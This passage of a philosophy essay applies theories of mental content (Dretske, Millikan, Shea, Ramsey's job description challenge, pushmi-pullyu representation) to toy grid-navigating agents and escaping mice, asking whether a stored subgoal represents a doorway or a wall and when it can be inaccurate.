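Spitzer used Fred Dretske's account to defend tacit representation. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, sets out a later version of it. An inner state V *indicates* a condition T if finding the agent in that state makes the condition more probable:

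P(T | V) > P(T).

The state represents T if, in addition, the agent has the state because it indicates T.

Suppose the doorway is equally likely to be in any of the three rows. The agent learns the right row nine times in ten, and its mistakes are split equally between the other two. If its memory contains "row 2", the probability that the doorway is in the middle row rises from 33% to 90%, and the probability that the top cell of the fourth column is solid rises from 67% to 95%. The entry therefore indicates both the doorway and part of the wall, so we need its function to determine which of the two it represents.

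Shea describes Dretske's model case, an animal whose inner state depends on whether a peanut is to its left or right. Reaching to the matching side gets the animal the peanut, so it learns to reach according to that state. The sensing agent fits this pattern well. Its signal comes on when the next cell is solid, and makes the agent slide along the wall because it indicates a solid cell. On Dretske's account, the signal represents that cell while the agent stands next to it.

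The stored doorway fits Dretske's account less well. It does not switch on and off with the presence of a doorway, and it never indicated the doorway before it began to steer the agent. Shea points out that the account requires a correlation that exists before learning puts it to use. A follower of Dretske could reply that if an agent counts how often each cell appears on its successful runs, the doorway has a high count before the agent first aims there. Learning would then have turned the count into a target because the count indicated a way through.

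Inherited subgoals raise a different problem. Dretske accepts that natural selection can give a state the function of indicating something, but he denies that the state's content then explains what the animal does. Shea thinks Dretske is wrong to deny this.

### What the steering needs in order to work

Ruth Millikan calls the process that uses a state its *consumer*. On her view, the state represents whatever condition must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way, meaning the way that accounts for its past successes. The consumers of a honeybee's dance are the bees that fly off in the direction the dance gives. They find nectar in the normal way only if there is nectar in that direction, so the dance represents that there is nectar there.

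The consumer of the stored doorway is the subgoal agent's steering, which always steps to a cell nearer the target. The steering gets the agent across in the normal way if such steps lead from the left room to row 2, column 4, and from there to the goal. This condition is about open cells and would still hold if someone removed the wall, so on this reading the subgoal represents a way through but not the wall.

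The result changes if the steering's job is to get the agent across by a shortest route. The normal condition then requires that no shorter route exists, which in these rooms means that the top cell of the fourth column is solid. The bottom cell still does not matter, because a route through the bottom row would take 10 moves. On Millikan's account, the content can therefore include part of the wall, but only if past agents kept their subgoals because their trips were short, not just because they arrived.

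Shea credits Millikan with the observation that a bee's dance can have a definite function even at an angle no bee has danced before, such as exactly 42.5° to the vertical. It has one because bees evolved to respond to dances by a general rule that links angles to directions. Similarly, agents whose ancestors met doorways only in the top two rows could store an entry for a doorway in the bottom row, and that entry would have a function as soon as they stored it.

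A single consumer for each state is harder to find in the map agent, because its search combines many marks before it produces a route. Shea finds the same difficulty in the rat's brain and builds his own account without consumers.

### Tasks that need explaining

Shea begins with the outcomes a system produces. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. It is *stabilised* if producing it in the past helped the system's ancestors to survive and reproduce, taught the system to produce it again, or kept the organism alive. The bacterium *E. coli* is an example of the last case. It swims straight until it detects a rise in a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This tends to take it away from the chemical, which helps it survive and continue to behave this way.

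A simpler definition might count any effect that helps keep its own cause in place. Shea rejects this because it would include a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it.

Shea defines a *task function* as an outcome that is robust and either stabilised or intended by a designer. For the subgoal agent, getting from the left room to the goal is robust. If we start the agent in any of the nine cells on the left, or push it off course, it still reaches the doorway and then the goal. Shea's account excludes the marble rolling along a groove because the marble does not adjust to anything. He excludes a ball that shakes itself until it reaches the bottom of a crater for the same reason.

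The outcome is stabilised if the entry came from learning or selection. A designer's intention also gives the agent a task function, but Shea sets such cases aside because he wants to explain where content comes from in the first place, and the designer's thoughts already have content.

A subgoal that matches the doorway by chance has no task function at first. Shea describes a similar case in which an earthquake in a workshop assembles a machine that always travels to one spot on a bench. If another accident sends it to a different spot, nothing determines whether it has failed or has a new target. Once the machine has kept itself going by recharging at the first spot, missing that spot counts as a failure. A subgoal that matched by chance could likewise acquire content after a few crossings, if the agent learned from them to keep it.

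### How a stored target gets its content

A task function specifies what needs explaining. According to Shea, a system has representations if it performs the task by computing over inner states that have useful relations to the world. One such relation is correlation, provided that it holds for the same reason in new cases as in old ones. Suppose someone learns that a shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and also avoids leaves of that colour. If the leaves happen to be poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person is right only by accident. The subgoal agent would also be right only by accident in another building whose doorway happened to be in the same cell.

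Shea's own example is close to the subgoal agent. A small machine moves along a line and stops at a target. One inner quantity, *r*, tracks its position, and another, *t*, holds the target. The machine computes

δ = t − r

and sets the speed of its wheels from δ, so that it slows to a stop as δ reaches zero. The value of *t* varies at random until the machine happens to find a power source, and then stays fixed. From then on, *t* correlates with the location of the power source and δ with the distance to it. These correlations explain how the machine gets back to recharge, so Shea says that *t* represents where the power source is.

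The subgoal agent does this in two dimensions and has a second target after the first. At the start, it is one row and three columns from the doorway, a distance of 4. On Shea's account, the stored row and column represent the doorway's location, and the difference between that location and the agent's position represents how far away the doorway is.

The entry also correlates with solid cells. Shea chooses among correlations by asking which one explains the system's success without relying on a further correlation. A frog has cells in its eye that respond to small dark moving things. To explain how the frog feeds using that correlation, we have to add that such things tend to be flies. The correlation between the eye cells and flying food explains it directly, so by Shea's test the cells represent flying food.

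He also offers a test. Weakening the correlation that gives a state its content should make the system succeed less often. An agent that stores the right row nine times in ten crosses on 90% of trips, because it gets stuck whenever it heads for a solid cell. If it stored a random row, it would cross on a third of trips. If the doorway stays in the middle row and someone opens the bottom cell of the wall on half of all days, the entry no longer carries any information about the bottom cell, but the agent crosses as often as before. By this test, the entry represents the doorway and not the bottom of the wall.

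The top cell can give a different result. Suppose that cell is open on half of all days, and the agent relearns its targets each morning from feedback that rewards short trips. The agent stores no doorway and takes 6 moves when the cell is open, but stores the doorway and takes 8 when the cell is solid. The presence of an entry then correlates with a blocked direct route, and this correlation explains how the agent always takes a shortest route. By Shea's definition, the presence of the entry would represent that the direct route is blocked, while its coordinates represent where the doorway is.

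In *Content without Function*, Rupert (2021) objects that Shea gives success too large a role. He argues that cognitive scientists try to explain why behaviour departs from what chance would predict, whether or not it succeeds at anything. For example, after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Psychologists can explain this response with representations, but it is neither a success nor a failure. One could say the same of the mice on the platform, since researchers can explain why the mice run to the missing edge without deciding whether they should.

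Rupert also suggests the best reply, which is that much of Shea's framework might still work without the emphasis on success. Correlations could still help to explain why a pattern of behaviour became stable. But Shea wanted to use success to tell a wrong representation from one with a new content, and a stable pattern gives us no obvious way to do that.

### A match between two orders

The accounts so far treat each subgoal separately. But the order of subgoals in a hierarchy might also represent something that no single subgoal does. In the sketch below, three walls separate four rooms, and A, B and C are the doorways.

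```
S  .  .  #  .  .  .  B  .  .  .  #  .  .  G
.  .  .  #  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  #  .  .  .
.  .  .  A  .  .  .  #  .  .  .  C  .  .  .
```

A subgoal agent with the list A, B, C, G gets from S to G in 22 moves, the fewest possible. Let *R* hold between two entries when the agent pursues one before the other, and let *R\** hold between two places when anyone making this trip must pass one before the other. There is a *structural correspondence* between the list and the rooms if some function *f* maps entries to places so that, for every pair of entries,

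R(v_i, v_j) if and only if R\*(f(v_i), f(v_j)).

Here each entry maps to its own doorway, and the two relations match on every pair.

They do not always match. Suppose a door has two locks, and the keys lie in opposite corners of the room. A list puts subgoals in a single sequence, so an agent that follows one has to fetch one key before the other, although either order would work. Of the six ordered pairs that the two keys and the door can form, *R* holds for three and *R\** for two. A hierarchy that records only which subgoals must precede which others can match the world exactly.

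Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. Given any two collections of the same size, we can pair their items however we like and then define a relation on one collection that mirrors any relation on the other. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before British surveyors mapped them. He argues that a correspondence gives a system's states content only if the system's processing responds to the relation between those states, the matching relation in the world matters to the system's task, and the match helps to explain how the system performs that task.

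### Using the match or merely having it

Suppose two agents make the same trip through the four rooms, heading for doorway A, then B, then C. One keeps the doorways in a list and moves on to the next entry whenever it reaches a doorway. The other has a table with a line for each room, such as "in room 2, head for B", and looks up the room it is in.

If we shuffle the entries without changing their coordinates, only the agent with the list is affected. The three doorways can be listed in six orders, and this agent reaches the goal with only one of them. If B comes first, for instance, it heads right along the top row and gets stuck at the first wall. The agent with the table succeeds with all six because it never uses the order of the lines, so only the agent with the list exploits the match.

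A toy car that Cummins invented raises the same question. A pin in the slot of a card steers the car's wheels, and the card moves past the pin as the car moves forward. If the slot has the same bends as the track, the car gets round without touching the sides. Shea argues that the car uses the match between card and track, because the distance it has travelled determines where the pin sits in the slot. If the car constantly detected its place on the track, it would not need distances along the card and would not use the match.

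*R* should be defined slightly differently, as the order of entries in the agent's memory rather than the order in which the agent pursues them. Shea requires the representing relation between inner states to exist independently of how the system later uses them, and the order of pursuit is a fact about use. Without this requirement, a table would qualify simply because the agent responds to its lines in a certain sequence. The list does have an order in memory, and the agent uses it to choose its next target.

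On Shea's account, then, the list can represent that A must come before B. The list has no entry for any solid cell, but it represents a consequence of the walls, since an agent would not have to pass A before B if the walls were gone. This is as close as a fixed list comes to representing the walls.

### Subgoals that an agent can recombine

A fixed list works in one direction only. To go from room 4 to room 1, the agent must pass C, then B, then A, so it needs another list. Four rooms allow 12 trips from one room to another. An agent with a separate list for each trip would store 20 doorway entries, and if B moved, it would have to correct 8 of the 12 lists.

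Suppose an agent instead stores each doorway once, together with the two rooms it joins. To get from room 4 to room 2, it finds that C leads to room 3 and that B leads from room 3 to room 2. It can make all 12 trips with three entries, and if B moves, it needs to correct only one entry. It uses the relations between its subgoals to work out routes it has never taken.

Shea's main biological example works in a similar way. *Place cells* in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. On their own, they indicate only where the rat is. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, so a rat standing still can activate a sequence of cells that matches a route. Shea supposes that rats compare several sequences and follow the shortest. If so, they exploit a match between which cells activate each other and which places are close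 together.

By the definition used here, the recombining agent has an explicit map, because its entries stand for places and connections and it uses them to find routes. Its subgoals are the points on that map. The agent arguably represents how the rooms connect, but it does not store where the walls run. If someone knocked a hole in a wall, the agent could add a new doorway to its map but could not identify which solid cell was gone.

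### Content that an agent does not use yet

For Dretske, Millikan and Shea, content depends on what an agent does with its inner states or on why it has them. Millikan's account belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that base content on biological function, and Shea's is close to it. In 2006, Cummins and four colleagues argued that teleosemantics cannot explain *unexploited content*, which is content that a representation has but the system cannot yet use.

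The map agent shows why they think such content must exist. Its grid has two solid cells in the fourth column, but nothing in the agent can count them. If a programmer adds a routine for counting solid cells, the agent will immediately get the right answer. It seems natural to say that the grid contained this information about the wall all along and the agent has now learned to use it. If content required use, there would have been no information in the grid for the agent to learn to use.

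Shea can reply with the idea of a *potentially* exploitable correspondence. A rat whose place cells do not yet activate one another has something useful, because learning can easily build the connections. So does the map agent before it has a way to count. Both have a resource that can become a representation of something new, and that may be all the explanation of learning requires. Shea also needs content to depend on use in some way, because otherwise the pebbles would have content too.

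The reply only partly answers the objection. The marks on the grid already represent individual cells, and the number of solid cells follows from what the marks represent. It would be odd to say that the grid doesn't represent a two-cell wall until someone writes a routine to count the cells.

Even if Cummins and his colleagues are right, the subgoal agent gains little. A new routine could compute from the agent's list for the four rooms that A and C are eight columns apart in the same row, but no routine could tell whether the cells between them are solid, because the same coordinates fit many different layouts.

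### The job description challenge

Ramsey's challenge, as Facchin explains it, is that a representation must have content and also function as a representation inside the system. In Ramsey's view, Dretske's conditions provide content but not the right kind of function. For example, a gun's firing pin indicates the trigger's position, since someone has probably pulled the trigger when the pin is touching the bullet, and gunsmiths include the pin because of this link. But nobody thinks the pin represents anything, because it only passes on the effect of the trigger pull.

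States that reliably respond to some condition, as the pin does, go by the name of *receptors*. The sensing agent's signal for a solid cell is a receptor, so it fails the challenge. Ramsey thinks that inner states can meet it by working as maps do. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski turns this idea into four conditions:

- The inner structure resembles its target, in the sense of a structural correspondence.
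- The resemblance guides the system's actions towards the target.
- The structure can do this when the system has no causal contact with the target.
- The system can detect errors in the structure.

The agent with the list for four rooms meets the first three conditions. The order of its entries matches the order of the doorways and guides the agent through them. The agent also heads for each doorway without sensing it. It fails the fourth condition because, when someone bricks up a doorway, the agent stops in front of it and registers no error. A programmer could fix this by making the agent delete any target it cannot reach. The map agent meets all four conditions if it compares its marks with the cells it senses.

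Facchin argues that these conditions are too weak because receptors can meet them. As a room warms up, the metal strip in a thermostat gets longer, so longer lengths correspond to higher temperatures. A defender could object that the thermostat doesn't use this order. Facchin replies that it must use the order in time. If the room goes from cool to warm to hot but the strip passes through the matching lengths in another order, the thermostat switches the heating at the wrong times.

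He then describes a smoke detector on a ceiling. Some fires give off heavy toxic fumes that stay near the floor, where the detector can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes last. The engineer also fits a timer that silences the alarm unless a heat sensor confirms that there was a fire. On Facchin's reading, the capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet it works only as a battery. He concludes that structural representations, as Gładziejewski defines them, do not meet Ramsey's challenge.

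In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga thinks that critics such as Facchin and the defenders of structural representation misunderstand each other. A cell in a cricket's ear fires much faster when there is ultrasound, which may come from a hunting bat. The two firing rates correspond to two kinds of sound, but the cricket does not use the relation between the rates. It would escape just as often if the cell fired 100 times faster for ultrasound instead of 50 times faster, as long as it still did so at the right moments.

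This gives a good answer to Facchin's point about time. If every state of the thermostat's strip occurs at the right temperature, the states automatically occur in the right order, so the order has no separate effect. In the list for the four rooms, however, changing only the order makes the agent fail, even though each entry still names a real doorway. The capacitor has no comparable relation between its parts, so an account that requires a system to use such relations can exclude the capacitor and include the list.

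A critic could object that a washing machine's program also works only if it washes, rinses and spins in that order. Shea's robustness requirement rules out a simple timer, which runs the same steps whatever is in the drum. But many machines adjust each step to what they sense, and it is much less clear that these fail the requirement. If the list of subgoals represents an order that the world imposes, some washing machines may represent such an order too.

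### What "structural representation" can mean

Artiga also has doubts about the concept. He distinguishes five definitions, each adding a requirement to the one before. The last column of the table applies them to the original subgoal agent with its single doorway.

| What the definition adds | Example that meets it | Subgoal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The match explains how the system uses its states | The cricket's ultrasound cell | Yes |
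| The system uses relations between its states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | Yes |
| Some component responds to those relations | Brain cells that respond when other cells fire together | Yes |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on its states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one | Yes |
| The system can use its states offline, without current input driving them | A rat's place cells | No |

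The subgoal agent does so well because its steering compares two inner states, its target and its own position. It finds the difference between their rows and the difference between their columns, then adds the two, and the total matches its distance from the doorway. An insect does much the same when it moves to reduce the difference between what it sees and a remembered view of a feeding place. A single subgoal can therefore be part of a structural representation of a distance, but not of a wall.

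Artiga argues that none of the definitions gives defenders what they want, a clear kind of representation that counts as one because it uses a structural match. The early definitions include simple detectors or very basic learning. The later ones exclude these, but the added features alone may be what makes the remaining cases representations. Crickets and rats both rely on a structural match in some sense, so the match cannot explain why the rat is a much clearer case of representation. Offline use might explain it instead. He also doubts that the added features belong together, because a body clock, for example, can keep time for days without daylight although it is only a detector of time.

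The best reply is that a structural match may determine what a representation is about, even if it isn't what makes something a representation. Artiga addresses only what makes something a representation, and offline use can't explain why it has one content instead of another. When the recombining agent tries out C and then B before setting off from room 4, the trial is useful only because the link between the two entries matches a passage between two doorways. Artiga accepts that such matches can help explain success, so his argument leaves open the possibility that they fix what a hierarchy represents.

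### Steering by what is absent

The demand for offline use comes from the old idea that a representation stands in for something in its absence. Artiga quotes Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who call tasks "representation-hungry" if they require reasoning about things that are absent, do not exist or might have been otherwise. Such tasks are hard to explain without representations because the agent has nothing to respond to.

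Planning is a task of this kind. An agent that compares two routes before it sets off has taken neither, and it will never take the one it rejects. It senses the same things at the start whichever route is better. So something inside the agent must vary with how good each route is and affect its choice in place of the routes themselves.

The sensing agent never needs such a stand-in for an obstacle, because it deals with solid cells only when it meets them. The subgoal agent needs one for the doorway, because it can sense only neighbouring cells but heads for the doorway from its first step, when it is four moves away. The mice that ran to the end of the wall in the dark needed one too, and those that ran there after the wall had gone were heading for an edge that no longer existed.

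But acting in something's absence is not enough. Facchin describes a robot that spins round to look for a target it can't see because of random activity in one of its artificial neurons. It would spin the same way wherever the target was. The subgoal agent's path depends on where the doorway was during learning, so its entry is a better candidate for a stand-in. The capacitor is a harder case. Its alarm lasts longer when there are more fumes, which the detector never senses, but only because both depend on how long the fire burned.

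Comparing alternatives is harder to explain without representations. Before it moves, the map agent can follow a route on its grid until it reaches a solid cell, then try another. The recombining agent can do the same with doorways. The subgoal agent never does this, because its memory holds only one way across. The argument from planning therefore supports representations of walls in the map agent and of connections in the recombining agent, but at most a stand-in for the doorway in the subgoal agent.

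The argument also depends on how an agent reaches its choices. An agent that looks up stored answers, as in the stiff-door example, could behave exactly like the map agent without comparing any routes. Recordings such as those from the rat's place cells are therefore better evidence that an animal is planning than a well-chosen route is.

### How the three agents fare

The table gives what each account allows the agents to represent about the rooms. It leaves out the goal, which all three register directly.

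| Account | Sensing agent | Subgoal agent | Map agent | What the subgoal verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske: information with a function | The next cell is solid | The doorway, with some strain | Open and solid cells | Whether the entry became a target because something in the agent already indicated the doorway |
| Millikan: what the consumer needs | The next cell is solid | A way through at the stored cell | Open and solid cells | Whether the steering's job is to arrive or to arrive by a shortest route |
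| Shea: correlations that explain success | The next cell is solid | The doorway, and sometimes that the direct route is blocked | Open and solid cells | How the agent got the entry, and whether feedback rewarded short trips |
| Shea: structural correspondence | Nothing | Distance to the doorway, and the order of several doorways | The layout | Whether the agent uses the order of its entries or only has it |
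| Cummins and colleagues: unexploited content | Nothing lasting | Also the distances between stored doorways | Also facts it cannot yet use, such as the size of the wall | Whether content can exist before the agent can use it |
| Ramsey's challenge, on Gładziejewski's conditions | Fails | Fails as built | Passes if it checks its marks | Whether the agent can detect a wrong entry |
| Guidance by what is absent | Fails | Passes for the doorway only | Passes for doorway and wall | Whether a stand-in is enough or the agent must also compare routes |

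## Whether a subgoal can be inaccurate

On several of these accounts, the doorway location stored by the subgoal agent represents a way through the wall. If so, it must be possible for the stored location to be wrong. But the agent uses it only as a place to head for, and a destination doesn't seem to be something that can be true or false.

### Two arguments that it cannot

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that the same list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory, as Millikan (1995) recounts in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag's contents when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*, which correspond to Martínez's imperative and indicative contents.

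The stored doorway looks like a shopping list. If the agent stops short of the doorway, we would normally blame the agent's movements, not the entry. This suggests the following argument:

1. A subgoal is purely directive.
2. A purely directive state can be satisfied or unsatisfied, but it can't be accurate or inaccurate.
3. A state represents how the world is only if it can be inaccurate.
4. So a subgoal does not represent how the world is.

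A subgoal could still represent an outcome. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a directive state is a representation if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. The heart does not qualify, because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting. The stored doorway seems to qualify, since it brings the agent to the doorway from any of the nine cells on the left, with different moves from each. On this account, it represents the agent being in the doorway, not a fact about the rooms.

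The second argument is about tuning. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, describe what they call the *hard problem of content*, which is to explain in scientifically respectable terms how a state can represent the world as being a certain way, and so be true or accurate. Applied to subgoals, it gives this argument:

1. Tuning makes a subgoal covary with an obstacle.
2. Covariation sets no standard of truth that a subgoal could fail to meet.
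3. A state has content only if there is such a standard.
4. So tuning does not give a subgoal content.

Tree rings show why the second premise is plausible. If a tree grows two rings in one year, someone who counts them may get its age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake.

### Describing and directing at once

Millikan argues that a state can be both descriptive and directive. Her simplest example is a hen's food call. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, because its function is to bring them to food. It also describes food as being where the hen is calling, because the call benefits the chicks only if food is there. If the hen calls when there is no food, the description is false, and the chicks can come as directed and still go hungry.

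The call is one of Millikan's *pushmi-pullyu* representations. Another of her examples is very close to the subgoal agent. There is evidence that a bee that has followed a dance marks the nectar's location on an inner map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, Millikan counts the mark as pushmi-pullyu too. The subgoal agent also uses its entry only to go to a location, and going there helps only if there is a way through. By the same reasoning, the entry both directs the agent to row 2, column 4, and describes that cell as a way through.

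Millikan argues that these states are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, not a combination of the two. To use a pure description, an agent must be able to combine it with a goal and infer what to do. The map agent does something like this when it searches its grid for a route to its goal. The subgoal agent can't combine facts with goals in this way, so if its entry describes anything, that same entry must also direct the agent's action.

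In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) also question the separation. Standard reinforcement learning gives an agent a set of states and a separate reward function that scores them. In their framework, both come from the agent's goal, which is a ranking of probability distributions over sequences of actions and observations. Distributions that are equally good for the goal form a single *telic state*. Someone who only wants to get to the park can treat all routes as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass their favourite café from those that don't.

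In the two rooms, an agent that wants only to reach the goal can divide its trips into those that reach it and those that do not. If it wants to arrive within 8 moves, every trip it prefers goes through the doorway. Whether the doorway matters to how the agent classifies its trips therefore depends on what the agent wants.

However, this reply to the first argument is weaker than Millikan's. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it needs to predict the results of each course of action. If someone moves the doorway, the model becomes inaccurate, and the classification does too, but only because it depends on the model. Their framework shows that a goal can shape what an agent distinguishes, but not that a subgoal can work without a separate description of the rooms.

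### Whether the description does any work

Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's have to treat every representation as pushmi-pullyu, meaning both descriptive and directive. If he is right, saying that the stored doorway describes something is uninformative, because every directive state would automatically describe something.

Shea tries to avoid this result by defining the two kinds of content separately. A state has directive content if it brings about some condition and doing so helps explain how the system performs its task. It has descriptive content if the explanation depends on some condition holding, but not on the state having brought it about. The stored doorway meets both definitions. It brings the agent to the middle of the fourth column, and the trip succeeds because that cell is open, which the stored doorway did not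 cause.

In Shea's clearest example of a state with both directive and descriptive content, different parts of the system use the two contents. The brain's command to raise an arm makes the arm go up. Other motor systems respond to the same command by tensing leg and pelvic muscles to keep the body balanced, before any feedback from the arm arrives. For these systems, the command works as a description of where the arm is about to be.

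The subgoal agent has no second system of this kind, but a designer could add one. Suppose that before it leaves, the agent adds up the distances between its targets, 4 + 4 = 8 moves, to decide how much to charge its battery. The entry now helps to describe the agent's own trip. If someone removes the wall, the estimate is still right, because the agent still makes the detour. Millikan thinks human intentions may work this way, guiding our actions while also letting us plan around them. So a second use can give the descriptive half a larger role without making it a description of the wall.

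In the original agent, the description has no effects separate from those of the directive. It still helps explain the agent's behaviour, because whether the stored cell is open helps determine whether heading there works. This is enough to reject the first premise of the first argument, provided that a state's function can give the state a truth condition, which Hutto and Myin deny.

### From function to truth

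In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) accept that covariation is not content, but they point out that Millikan's theory does not rely on covariation alone. A correlation holds between kinds of event across many cases, but a function can also determine what each individual signal is supposed to correspond to. When the agent that learns the doorway's row correctly nine times in ten gets it wrong, the overall correlation is unchanged, but that entry fails to match the doorway, and the steering needs a match to do its job.

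Hutto and Myin accept that biological functions set standards for how an organism deals with its surroundings. They think this falls short of content because we can fully explain those dealings without mentioning content, and because truth requires a special kind of standard, like those that language users commit themselves to. On their view, content arose with social practices, and simpler minds are directed at things without representing them as being any particular way.

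Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, replies that earlier theories had already solved the problem by appealing to more than covariation. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of holding mental representation to a stricter standard than language. He argues that if they applied one standard to both, they would have to accept representations in basic minds or give up on meaning altogether. Hutto and Myin answer this kind of criticism by saying they can draw on more sciences to explain content, including anthropology and developmental psychology.

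For an agent as simple as the subgoal agent, this dispute is partly about words. Both sides can accept that the entry no longer matches the doorway and that the steering depended on that match. They disagree about whether to call the mismatch a falsehood. A failure of function is not always a falsehood, since a heart that stops pumping has not misrepresented anything. Defenders of content therefore need to show that calling some failures misrepresentation helps to explain them.

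### Acting sensibly on a wrong picture

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, offer an argument of this kind. It concerns agents that are *instrumentally rational*, meaning that they choose means suited to their goals:

1. The agent is instrumentally rational.
2. If an agent is instrumentally rational and represents its situation well enough, it chooses means that are likely to work.
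3. Sometimes this agent chooses means that are not likely to work.
4. So in those cases it is either not rational or does not represent its situation well enough.
5. Since it is rational, it does not represent its situation well enough.

Their example is Alice, a student who waits for a bus she remembers as coming at 9:05. The company cancelled the service the day before, so waiting won't get her to the university. She is not being irrational, though, because she falsely believes the bus is coming. They add that a dog can make the same kind of mistake when it looks for a bone that its owner has taken away.

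The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks. An agent can fail to represent its situation well enough either by representing it wrongly or by not representing the relevant part. The sensing agent that walked into a dead end had no picture of what lay ahead, so it can't have represented it wrongly.

Bielecka and Miłkowski could reply that ignorance does not explain what Alice does. Plenty of people have not heard about the cancellation, but only someone who expects a bus stands at that stop at that time. Similarly, not knowing that the doorway has moved doesn't explain why the subgoal agent goes to row 2, column 4, but the entry does explain it. This is a good reason to treat an out-of-date subgoal as more than missing information.

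They extend the argument to processes inside an agent by replacing "rational" with "functioning properly", but they do not think every device that tracks something can misrepresent it. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, responds to changes in speed but cannot check whether its response is accurate. A controller that compared two independent measures of speed could check this. By this standard, the subgoal agent as built probably does not misrepresent anything, because it never checks whether its entry is accurate.

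### Four trips through the two rooms

The trips below illustrate the difference between an error and a failure. In each one, the agent starts in the top left cell, and something has changed since it learned its subgoal.

In the first case, someone has removed the wall. The agent goes to where the doorway was and then to the goal, which takes 8 moves when 6 would be enough. If the entry describes only a way through, it remains true despite the two wasted moves, because the agent can still get through that cell. If the entry's presence also represents that the direct route is blocked, as it can when the agent learns from feedback that rewards short trips, that part is now false.

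In the second case, someone has moved the doorway to the bottom row, and the agent gets stuck where the old one was. The entry describes a doorway where there is none, so it is wrong about the world, and this error causes the trip to fail.

In the third case, the rooms have not changed, but one of the agent's wheels jams in the third cell of the middle row. The agent stops in the same place as in the second case, but in front of an open doorway. The entry is true, and the agent has failed to act on it. Shea's account allows for this, since behaviour can fail in execution even when a system represents everything correctly.

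In the fourth case, two faults cancel out. The agent has wrongly stored the doorway as being in row 3, the bottom row, and its sensor has started to add one to every row number. It therefore registers the middle row as row 3, goes through the real doorway and reaches the goal in 8 moves. The trip succeeds by luck, since the stored location is false.

| What has changed | There is a way through at the stored cell | The direct route is blocked | Agent reaches the stored cell | Agent reaches the goal |
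|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall removed | True | False | Yes | Yes, with two moves wasted |
| Doorway moved | False | True | No | No |
| Wheel jammed | True | True | No | No |
| Wrong row stored and sensor faulty | False | True | No, although it registers that it has | Yes |

The second and third cases look the same from outside, but the agent could tell them apart with one more rule. If it stops short of its target, it could sense whether the target cell is open and delete the entry only if the cell is solid. It would then correct the entry because the entry was false, not just because the trip had failed, which is close to what Bielecka and Miłkowski ask for.

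The new rule would not help when the wall is gone. The agent still reaches its target, so it never checks anything and can go on making an unnecessary detour indefinitely.

### When it pays to be wrong

A false subgoal can also be useful without any luck. Suppose the top cell of the wall is open on 50 days out of 100, and the agent decides each morning whether to use the doorway. It notices the opening on 30 of the 50 open days and never mistakes a solid cell for an open one. If it uses the doorway whenever it is unsure, it does so on 70 days, including 20 when the direct route is open.

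If the entry's presence represents that the direct route is blocked, it is false on those 20 days. But each false entry adds only two moves, whereas the agent would get stuck against the wall if the entry were missing on a day when the top cell is solid. Shea accepts that learning or evolution can favour false alarms for this reason. On this reading, the agent is working as it should even though it often misrepresents the rooms.

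A simple agent's representations can be useful but inaccurate only within limits. Shea discusses a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a creature represents a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, so it runs faster and survives more often. Shea replies that if the creature used this state only to flee, we would have no reason to say that the state meant 20 feet. It would just be the state the creature is in when a predator is 30 feet away. It could mean 20 feet only if the creature also used it for something else, such as aiming stones.

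The same applies to an agent that always stores the cell just beyond the doorway. It still crosses in 8 moves. As long as the agent uses the entry only for steering, we can treat the entry as a correct record of that cell. The entry would be a mistake about the doorway only if the agent also used it for something that needed the doorway's exact position, such as fitting a new door.

### The mouse at the missing edge

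The mice that ran to where a wall used to end are in much the same position as the agent in the first case. If a mouse's subgoal represents only a place from which it can reach the shelter, the subgoal is still true after the wall is gone. The subgoal is inaccurate only if it also represents an edge or that the direct route is blocked.

The detour alone is not enough evidence that a mouse wrongly represents the wall, because the simulated Q-learning agent made the same detour without storing any walls. That agent's estimate for the direct route is now too low, but this is an error about reward, not about a wall.

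Signs that the mouse notices a mistake would help show that its subgoal can be inaccurate. Bielecka and Miłkowski quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's comparison between Macbeth and a frog. Macbeth is sometimes startled by a dagger that isn't there but can discover his mistake, while a frog that snaps at pellets can't tell them from flies. If mice reliably stopped to search where the edge had been, and then changed their route on the next escape, this would suggest that they had expected an edge there. Surprise alone would be weaker evidence, since a mouse could also be surprised that a familiar place looked different.

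Researchers could also test how far a correction spreads. Suppose a mouse has learned to use both ends of the wall and then discovers that the left end is gone. If it represents the two ends as parts of one wall, it might stop running to the right end as well. A Q-learning agent would correct only its estimates for the places it had passed through. But a mouse that kept running to the right end might still have a map of the wall that it updates piece by piece, so stopping would be stronger evidence for a map than continuing would be against one.

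After removing the wall, researchers could also put food in a new place, where the straight path to it crosses the wall's old position. A Q-learning agent has no estimates for the new food yet, so nothing would lead it to make the old detour on its first trip. A mouse that still represented the wall would probably go around the place where it stood. However, an agent with a successor representation might also detour, because moving the reward doesn't erase its record of where actions lead. A detour would therefore be evidence against simple habit learning but would not prove that the mouse represents a wall.

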